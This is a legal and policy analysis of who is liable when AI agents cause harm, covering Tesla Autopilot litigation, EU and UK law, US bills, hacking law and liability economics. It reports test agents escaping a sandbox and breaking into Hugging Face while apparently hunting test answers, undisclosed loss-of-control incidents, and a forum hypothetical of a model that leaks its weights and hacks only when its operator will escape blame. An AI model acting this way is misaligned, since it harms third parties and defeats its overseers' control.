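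In August 2025 a jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.57 million, with $19.47 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (CarComplaints.com, *Benavides v. Tesla*). Florida applies several liability in this case, so Tesla does not have to pay McGee's share of roughly $86 million, and the victims get from him only what he agreed to in the settlement.

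But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the victims' entire loss, although it bore a third of the fault. A developer may still owe large damages when the user is mostly to blame.

McGee admitted that he was not driving safely. In a pretrial ruling, Judge Beth Bloom wrote that Tesla could still share responsibility, especially since McGee had testified that he thought Autopilot would prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025). She also allowed an expert to testify that Tesla's warnings and training were inadequate (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). McGee had received no training and did not know he could read the manual on the car's screen. In Tesla's own survey, nearly 7% of respondents thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. Bloom considered it reasonable to infer that McGee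 would have been less negligent if he had known the system's limits. On this view, a developer can be partly responsible for the user's carelessness as well as its own.

McGee wrongly believed that Autopilot would stop the car, whereas the haulage firm's manager had seen her agent produce illegal rotas. If a user already knows about a danger, a better warning would have told her nothing new, so the victim will struggle to prove that the developer's failure to give one caused the harm. The victim can still argue that the design was defective. The user's knowledge also strengthens the victim's claim against her.

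Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, according to a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby that supports Tesla, argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

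The victims had argued that the car needed three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not standard in 2019, and that the braking could make cars stop for threats that aren't there and cause other crashes. It warns that manufacturers will abandon safety technology if juries punish them for not adding more. That is plausible for the braking system but less convincing for the block, which would have stopped people from using Autopilot where it was dangerous.

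Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

### Britain's self-driving cars and Germany's search summaries

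Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives much more protection to the person in the driving seat. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, that person does not commit an offence because of how the car drives while the system is in control. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the driving. The person must still take over when the system properly prompts her to, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

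That immunity is from criminal liability. For compensation, a 2018 Act makes the car's insurer pay the victim first. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It may also be able to recover the money from an owner who altered the software in a way her policy prohibited, or who failed to install an update she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. British law thus gives people who tamper with an authorised system or neglect it much less protection than people who rely on it.

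McGee would not have qualified for the Act's protection, because Autopilot required him to keep watching the road. The haulage firm would not have qualified either, because no British regulator authorises scheduling agents. The Act can protect users because the government must first decide that the car is safe enough to drive without anyone watching. Nobody has made that judgement about a general-purpose AI agent, so there is little reason to excuse a user who has seen the agent break the law.

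In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the summaries and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". The judgment may not be final, and the consequences Schneier discusses depend on it being upheld.

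The court was right to reject this defence, at least where a summary harms someone other than the reader. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. A careful reader could have looked up the truth, but that does not help him, because many readers will not. The same reasoning applies to a developer that tells its customers to supervise their agent. A customer who ignores the instruction may bear a larger share of the liability, but the cyclist never received the instruction and could not have acted on it.

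In the German case, Google both built the AI and published its statements, so the court did not have to divide liability between a developer and a separate user. Someone who copied a false summary into a newspaper could still be liable for publishing it.

### The EU's new rules for makers

EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while in the United States it is still an open question whether software counts as one. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

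Under the directive, a maker cannot reduce what it owes a victim by proving that a third party also contributed to the harm. If the cyclist had her accident in Germany and proved that the agent was defective, the developer could have to pay her the full $90,000, even though the haulage firm was partly to blame. The developer would then have to seek the firm's share under national law. A court could still deduct the cyclist's own 10%. The developer could not use a contract with its customer to limit what it owed her.

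Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as a maker itself. A firm that retrained an agent to ignore the limits on hours might therefore be liable under the directive as well as in negligence.

The directive has important gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses:

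- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for professional purposes
- loss or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

Under the directive, the customer who lost her place at the gym would get nothing. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so an anonymous hobbyist who published a model's weights might owe nothing even if the victim found him. But a company that built those weights into a product it sold would be liable for the product.

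The directive leaves the liability of ordinary users to national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue users as well as developers. If a victim proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. For private users, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Herbosch warns that without such a presumption, victims must prove causation, and both developers and users have less incentive to be careful.

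### The bills in Congress

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build, Stanciuc reports. Several members of Congress have drafted bills to do this, but most of the bills barely address users.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025, covers both developers and users. Developers could face claims for defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product and strict liability, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A "deployer" would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The term must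 include at least some of the people this report calls users, since a deployer can be liable for misuse. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent.

On the original facts, the haulage firm did not modify its agent and used it for the job it was sold to do. So the firm would probably not be liable under the bill, even though it knew about the illegal rotas. The cyclist could still bring an ordinary negligence claim unless a court found that the claim conflicted with the bill. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only to the extent that the two conflict.

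Other parts of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* address the problems in the worked example. It has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", and it would require foreign developers to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers. That requirement would make a foreign company easier to sue, but it would not help the cyclist find an anonymous publisher who ignored it.

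Three other proposals would also increase developers' liability:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from March 2026, would allow negligence, strict-liability and warranty claims against developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes it as also covering state regulation of AI.
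- A bill by Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they did not put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
- A draft by Representative Lori Trahan, released in October 2026, would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

A separate bill on consumer agents, S. 5051, would have a federal agency identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and the limits of what its user has allowed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for an agent's unauthorised or mistaken acts as an open question. Its example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than she expected.

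Congress could also weaken existing law. Roll Call (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years. The draft could affect statutes such as AB 316, depending on its final wording.

None of these proposals seems close to becoming law. In a selective list of federal AI bills from August 2026, Steptoe (2026) recorded only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

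### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test.

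The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and that it told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because the company could have expected a problem that the whole industry has identified.

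The case could show how a court treats someone who keeps running agents after learning they misbehave. One of Bonta's claims is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an interference with rights the public shares. In an earlier public-nuisance case, *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former paint makers responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they actually knew it was dangerous. If the court follows that approach, it will have to decide what OpenAI knew about its agents and when. The lawsuit may also bring out internal records that later victims can use to show what developers, and perhaps well-informed business customers, knew by the summer of 2026.

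But the case cannot show how to divide liability between a developer and a user, because OpenAI was both. It trained the models, gave them the task and ran them on its own computers, with no customer involved.

The claims also differ from the cyclist's. Bonta is suing for the state under nuisance law and an unfair competition statute, not in negligence, so he does not have to prove that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. He wants court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Even if he wins, the case would not establish what a negligent developer owes the people its agents harm, and he might lose only because nuisance law was a poor fit. A court would have to divide the fault between user and developer if the same agents had attacked Hugging Face while working for a security company that had hired them from OpenAI,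 read about the earlier escapes and still set them a similar test on its own network.

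## When is knowing use a crime?

If the security company's agents broke into Hugging Face again, the company might have to pay damages, but that would not mean anyone there had committed a crime. A court can find a defendant negligent without deciding what he was thinking. Most serious crimes, however, require a guilty state of mind about the particular wrong, such as meaning to deceive an investor or knowing that goods are stolen. Knowing that AI agents sometimes break the law is far too general to meet that requirement.

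In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a man posted violent remarks on Facebook about his estranged wife and others. The judge let the jury convict him if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because that is a civil negligence standard, and the federal statute on threats required more. If an agent sends threats while trying to collect a debt, a user who should have foreseen the threats but did not would not be guilty under that statute.

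### Four states of mind

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, recognises four guilty states of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that they were meant to replace vaguer terms such as "maliciously". England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, considers the Code's provisions on this subject its most significant influence on American criminal law. From most to least blameworthy, a person acts:

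- purposely if she wants to bring about the result
- knowingly if she is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not she wants it
- recklessly if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it
- negligently if she is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it

Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness and negligence also require the user's conduct to be a gross departure from the legal standard, so carelessness that would make her liable in a civil case may not be enough to convict her. The prosecutor has to prove the required state of mind for each material element of the offence. If a statute doesn't specify one, the Code requires at least recklessness.

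In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user's guilt depends on what she knew and wanted when she gave the instruction.

| The user's position | Her likely state of mind about the fraud |
|---|---|
| She knows that AI makes mistakes | None of the four |
| She has seen reports that agents like this one deceive customers to meet sales targets, but gives fraud no thought | Negligent, if that was a gross departure from reasonable care |
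| This agent has already cheated investors for her once, and she repeats the instruction without adding any limits | Reckless, if she realises it may do so again |
| The agent has shown her its plan for the scheme, and she tells it to go ahead | Knowing |
| She repeats the instruction because she wants it to cheat investors again | Purposeful |

Only the last two positions would clearly support a fraud conviction. Federal wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, but some courts accept reckless indifference to the truth, so the user in the third position could also be at risk.

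### Crimes that require less than knowledge

When someone dies or is injured, recklessness or criminal negligence is often enough for a crime. Under the Code, killing recklessly is manslaughter and killing negligently is negligent homicide. If the cyclist had died, a manager who had corrected three illegal rotas, understood that exhausted drivers can kill people and then stopped checking could have faced a manslaughter charge. The haulage firm's manager checked every rota but failed to spot an illegal one, which looks much more like ordinary carelessness.

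Prosecutors have brought charges of this kind against people supervising automated cars. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

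Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors said Vasquez had been watching a television show on her phone, and charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, although federal investigators later found that its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

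Two cases don't establish much, especially since neither went to trial. Both drivers had a clear duty to watch the road, while someone who leaves an agent to work overnight may have no comparable duty. But in both cases prosecutors charged the driver and not the company that built the system.

Some offences require no guilty state of mind. Under the New Hampshire Criminal Code's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for example, a person can be guilty of a "violation", the least serious class of offence, without acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas driver accused of speeding said that his cruise control had stuck. The court upheld his conviction because he had chosen to hand part of the driving to an automatic device and remained responsible for the car's speed.

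Strict-liability offences can also reach executives who delegate. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, although he had left sanitation to his staff. His authority to prevent the problem was enough to make him liable unless he had been powerless to do so. An executive who handed the warehouse over to an AI agent would have no better defence.

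### Choosing not to know

When an offence requires knowledge, prosecutors can prove wilful blindness instead. Under the test from *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the deep-fryer case, a defendant is wilfully blind if they thought a fact highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court meant this to be harder to prove than recklessness, and described a wilfully blind person as someone who "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts".

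*United States v. Jewell* (1976) is the classic criminal case on deliberate ignorance. A man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld his conviction because the jury could find that he had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

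An agent's general unreliability will rarely make a particular crime likely enough for wilful blindness. If the agent breaks the law once in 50 tasks, the chance that any one task involves a crime is only 2%. A user who avoids reading its logs may be reckless, but she is not wilfully blind to a particular crime. If the money-making agent reports that its investment fund took in $60,000 last month and made no investments, and the user then tells it to stop sending reports, a jury could find that she thought fraud very likely and took a deliberate step to avoid confirming it.

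### Acting through someone who is innocent

The law treats a person as the offender when they commit a crime through an "innocent agent", someone who does not know what they are doing. In *Saunders and Archer*, a 1573 English case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but the wife was not. The Model Penal Code applies the same principle to someone who uses an "irresponsible" person, such as a young child. In either case, the person behind the act must have the state of mind that the crime requires.

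This doctrine makes a user guilty if she deliberately commits a crime through an AI agent. Courts don't strictly need it, since they can treat the software as her tool, like a burglar's crowbar. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), also punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if he or someone else did it directly. Because the statute requires willfulness, it doesn't cover a user who never meant the agent to do such an act.

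Innocent agency becomes more important when AI agents hire people. Krook imagines an agent planning a terrorist attack for its user. It pays one stranger to buy fertiliser, another to rent storage space and a third to buy tickets to a sporting event. None of them knows about the attack, but the user who ordered it is guilty. If a user asks the agent only to make money and it hires people to run a pyramid scheme, the user and the people hired may all be innocent.

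Prosecutors can use a person's instructions to help prove guilt even when a machine performs every forbidden act, as they did in the case of the trader Michael Coscia. In 2011 his software placed large orders on commodities markets and cancelled them before anyone could trade on them. This practice, called spoofing, moves prices by creating a false impression of demand. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work "like a decoy". A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and he received three years in prison. If an AI agent discovered spoofing by itself, its user would have given no such instruction, so prosecutors would need evidence that she found out and let it continue.

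### Why the user is not an accomplice

Aiding and abetting is a poor fit for a user who gives an AI agent money, passwords and encouragement. An accomplice is guilty of helping to commit an offence, so prosecutors must prove that somebody committed one, even if they never convict or find the main offender. An AI agent cannot be guilty of anything. The roles are also reversed, because the user is in charge and the agent is helping her.

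Complicity works better against people who help a human user, but it can be hard to prove. Jitesh Thakkar's company built software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. American prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them in 2019.

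Conspiracy is also a poor fit, because it requires an agreement between people. This can help an offender who replaces his partners with software. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator is guilty of foreseeable crimes that his partners commit to advance their plan. A fraudster with two human partners may be guilty of forgery if one of them forges a passport. If an AI agent forges it instead, prosecutors have to prove his own guilty state of mind about the forgery.

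Krook suggests that under English law, a user who orders one crime is generally also responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. He relies on *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), but the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). An accomplice must now intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intent. A user who knows that his agent tends to escalate therefore faces less legal risk than Krook implies.

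### Agents that enter other people's computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. One of its offences covers recklessly causing damage, but only by people who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. A user who merely suspects that her agent might break in has not committed that offence.

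In 1988 Robert Morris released a self-copying program, now known as the Morris worm, to enter other people's computers through security flaws. It multiplied far faster than he had expected and disabled machines across the country. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. He received three years' probation, community service and a fine.

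Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have made a similar choice before their agents broke into other companies' systems. Some of Anthropic's prompts described the agents' whole environment as simulated, but a configuration error had left them with access to real systems. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that the companies probably did not violate the Act, partly because no human decided to break in. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that, according to several law firms, no court has considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. A company that repeated the test after such an incident would have a weaker excuse, but knowing that a break-in was possible would still not amount to intending one.

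On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the Act to an AI agent, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and in March Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial.

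The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The Act punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, which the court read as meaning a person. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user accesses Amazon with its help. Stockopedia reports that Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", but the court did not need to answer because it ruled on access.

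The ruling does not make customers guilty of hacking. Accessing a website is a crime under the Act only if the access is unauthorised and intentional, and the court did not decide whether anyone's access was unauthorised. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court read the Act narrowly partly because Amazon's interpretation could "expose users themselves to criminal liability".

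A customer who sends an agent into her own account also has a good defence under *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not violate the Act by using it for an improper purpose. Breaking a website's rules is more likely to be a breach of contract, and the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

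Her position is less certain if the website's owner has told her to keep the agent out. In September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw the message "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". A customer who reads that and then disguises her agent can hardly say she didn't know Amazon objected. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. Courts have not yet decided whether a similar warning would make a customer's use of her own account unauthorised.

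The Ninth Circuit said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court also did not decide whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss it needed for a civil claim, or rule out that a developer might control an agent closely enough to count as the one accessing a computer. The result could also differ if a company's own servers contacted the website directly, as some agents' servers do.

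On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, and the case has returned to the trial court. Constantin reports that Amazon has since amended its complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

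If Bird had booked his classes in California, the ruling would suggest that he, not Anthropic, had accessed the gym's system, provided his agent worked through a computer he controlled. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he intended the agent to enter or change something off limits to him. His second request shows that he wanted a better place in the queue, which is much weaker evidence of that intent than a request to remove the person at the front would be.

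### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behavior their makers can neither predict nor control. Krook argues that AI agents create such a gap in criminal law. In his pyramid-scheme example, the user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people the agent hired may not have understood what they were doing. The agent itself cannot be guilty. Prosecutors may therefore have nobody to charge, even though investors lost money to a scheme that would plainly be a crime if a person had planned it.

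Krook considers the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios, which include an anonymous user and a network of many agents. The parties are the user, the agent, the developer and the hired workers. Of the 20 outcomes, he counts one in which the party is clearly guilty, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI agent itself, and there is no gap when one party is guilty and the other three are not.

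Other rules cover much of what remains. The investors may struggle to sue in negligence because their loss is purely financial, but the user has their money, and courts can often order even an innocent person to return the proceeds of a fraud. If the agent injures or kills someone, prosecutors can consider recklessness and criminal negligence. Krook's user discovers the scheme after a few weeks. If she then lets it keep taking money, prosecutors can argue that she has knowingly joined the fraud. If she had suspected it earlier and avoided finding out, they can argue wilful blindness.

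A user who suspects that her agent may cheat, but never learns enough to be wilfully blind, may be reckless. Many crimes of dishonesty require more than recklessness, so she can escape liability for them. The same problem arises with an employer who tells a salesman to hit his target and doesn't ask how, but prosecutors can charge the salesman if he commits fraud, and they can't charge an AI agent.

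Prosecutors can often charge his company as well. Mukherjee and Chang cite *New York Central v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court allowed a company to be convicted for its employees' crimes. That rule requires a guilty employee. If a human dispatcher at the haulage firm had knowingly invented a second driver to hide an illegal shift, prosecutors could have charged both him and the firm with falsifying records. If the agent does it and nobody at the firm knows, prosecutors have no employee's guilt to attribute to the firm. A regulator might still fine the firm for the overlong shift, and the cyclist can sue.

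## Would making knowing users liable lead to more lawful AI agents?

If the cyclist wins, she gets some money. Whether claims like hers would also make hauliers' agents obey the law depends on who gains when an agent breaks it.

Users already have a selfish reason to avoid agents whose mistakes hurt them. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li recalls that OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She bore that loss herself, so she needed no lawsuit to make her more careful. But when an agent breaks the law in its user's favour, someone else bears the loss. For example, a haulage firm whose agent schedules illegally long shifts delivers more goods with fewer drivers. If the firm has to pay for the resulting crashes, it can save money by buying a safer agent, adding safeguards or giving the agent less to do. If enough customers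 want safer agents, developers can charge more for agents that obey the law.

This argument is theoretical. No study seems to have measured whether liability changes how people buy or supervise AI agents. The nearest thing to evidence is an analogy from Ryan Calo, who told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security, but he was talking about the companies that make AI, not the people who use it.

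Tort law also makes users pay for harm rather than for illegality. Users owe no damages in tort for intrusions that damage nothing or for many purely financial losses, so they would not pay extra for an agent that refused to cause either. Liability should therefore reduce injuries more than it reduces lawbreaking.

### Taking care and doing less

The economist Steven Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something and how often they do it. A court in a negligence case can decide that a firm should have had a dispatcher confirm each route, but it can hardly decide that the firm should have run 35,000 routes instead of 40,000. A firm that takes reasonable care therefore pays for none of the remaining harm and can ignore it when deciding how much to do, whereas under strict liability the firm would pay for all of that harm.

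The firm's routing agent, which sends one lorry in 10,000 over a weak bridge, shows the difference. The expected harm is $4 per route, and a $1 confirmation prevents $3 of it. Suppose an optional trip earns the firm $1.60 before the costs of any confirmation or accident.

| Rule | What the firm does | Firm's expected profit on the trip | Expected harm that strangers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Runs the trip without confirming the route | $1.60 | $4.00 |
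| Negligence | Confirms the route and runs the trip | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| Strict liability | Cancels the trip, which would lose 40 cents even with a confirmation | $0 | $0 |

Both kinds of liability make the firm confirm the routes it runs, but only strict liability stops it from running a trip that earns it 60 cents and costs bridge owners a dollar.

The same figures show what the firm would pay for a better agent. If a rival product sent only one lorry in 100,000 over a weak bridge, a firm subject to negligence could skip the confirmation and save $1 per route. Under strict liability it would save $1.60, because its accident bill would fall too. Over 40,000 routes, the better agent is worth $40,000 more to the firm under negligence and $64,000 more under strict liability. But the firm will pay this only if it can tell which agent is better, and developers do not publish how often their agents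 send lorries over weak bridges.

Herbosch applies this kind of analysis to AI agents. He would make developers strictly liable, except where the harm comes from a user's free and informed decision or where the agent greatly benefits people other than the developer and its customers. He prefers negligence for users because he considers strict liability too inflexible, but a well-informed user of a simple tool would face something close to strict liability. He criticises current law for stopping short of this, because the Hand formula limits the precautions that even a well-informed user must take. Under Herbosch's standard, a haulage firm that confirmed every route might still have to pay for any damage that still occurred, which would give it a reason to cancel its least valuable trips.

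Without his exception for wider benefits, developers might build too few self-driving cars. An accident may help a developer make later cars safer, but the developer would have to pay for every injury and could not charge the people who avoid injury thanks to those safer cars. Herbosch concedes that reducing the developer's liability would leave injured people with losses they could do nothing to avoid, so he suggests that society cover part of those losses through compulsory insurance or subsidies. The exception gives little reason to reduce the haulage firm's liability, because it is hard to see what strangers gain when an agent plans its routes.

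### Why not make only the developer pay?

Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least cost avoider". Herbosch thinks this is generally the developer, which chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards. If 1,000 hauliers using the same scheduling agent each spent $2,000 on a rule that rejects overlong shifts, they would spend $2 million in total. The developer might add the rule for all of them for $20,000. It can also see failures across all its customers and spread the cost of preventing them through its prices.

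Anat Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. They can also pay more than most users, but Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where any damages award would bankrupt the company that created it.

However, prices are a crude way to influence users. If every haulier pays the same subscription, one that sends heavy lorries over old bridges pays no more than one that delivers flowers around town, and neither saves money by confirming routes. The user decides what task to set, which accounts the agent can reach and whether anyone supervises it. A developer cannot make those choices for every user, and often cannot see them.

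The developer may also be impossible to sue, for example if it published open weights anonymously. In that case, making only developers liable would leave nobody with a financial reason to prevent the harm.

The user's liability should add to the developer's, not replace it. Herbosch warns against encouraging developers to design agents that emphasise the user's negligence instead of agents that do less harm. For example, a developer could make an agent ask the user to approve 400 trivial actions a day, so that the developer could always blame a careless click. Dividing damages by percentage of fault gives developers less reason to do this, but only if juries notice the tactic.

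### The advantage of not knowing

A rule that makes users liable for what they know also gives them a reason not to find out. Suppose the haulage firm tests its agent on 1,000 old rotas and discovers that 12 of the results are illegal. If the firm then fixes the problem, the test helps its defence. If the fix costs more than the firm wants to spend, the test becomes the cyclist's best evidence, and the firm would have been legally better off not testing. Herbosch expects his rising standard of care to encourage developers to inform their customers, because informed customers will bear more of the responsibility, but customers may avoid the information for the same reason.

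*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 post on an online forum, prompted an argument about such incentives. One commenter said that negligence law could discourage AI companies from producing evidence of their models' risks, particularly while there is no agreed standard of care. Another imagined a Meta model, Instructotron 3000, that leaks its own weights and hacks its operator's enemies, but only when it predicts that the operator will escape liability. Its ideal operator would have heard rumours of this behaviour but "carefully avoided knowing too much". A sceptic replied that such an operator would already be negligent.

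The sceptic is right about the rumours, because constructive knowledge removes most of the benefit of ignoring warnings. Constructive knowledge works less well when nobody has produced the information yet. A court could find that a haulier should have spent $500 on a test before giving an agent control of its rotas, but it would be unlikely to expect the same of someone using an agent to book pilates. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest under a rule that requires actual knowledge, such as the sample duty on knowing users.

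US evidence law already deals with a similar problem. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so owners can fix a danger without the repair being treated as an admission of fault. The rule does not protect tests that a firm ran before the accident. Congress could extend the rule to those tests, but victims would then lose some of the best evidence against knowing users.

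Shifting the burden of proof would be more useful. Herbosch argues that if the law presumed that the agent's developer or user had caused the harm, both would keep careful logs to rebut it. A firm without records would then be worse off than one with imperfect records.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because a firm that must pay for every accident gains nothing by not knowing why they happen. This is roughly what *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes. Its author wrote it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and would make anyone who deploys a model, meaning whoever runs it, liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. The rule would cover crimes as well as civil claims. Where a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, for instance by reading the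 reasoning it wrote down. (A commenter pointed out that "no-fault" usually refers to a public compensation fund like New Zealand's, and that this proposal is closer to strict liability.)

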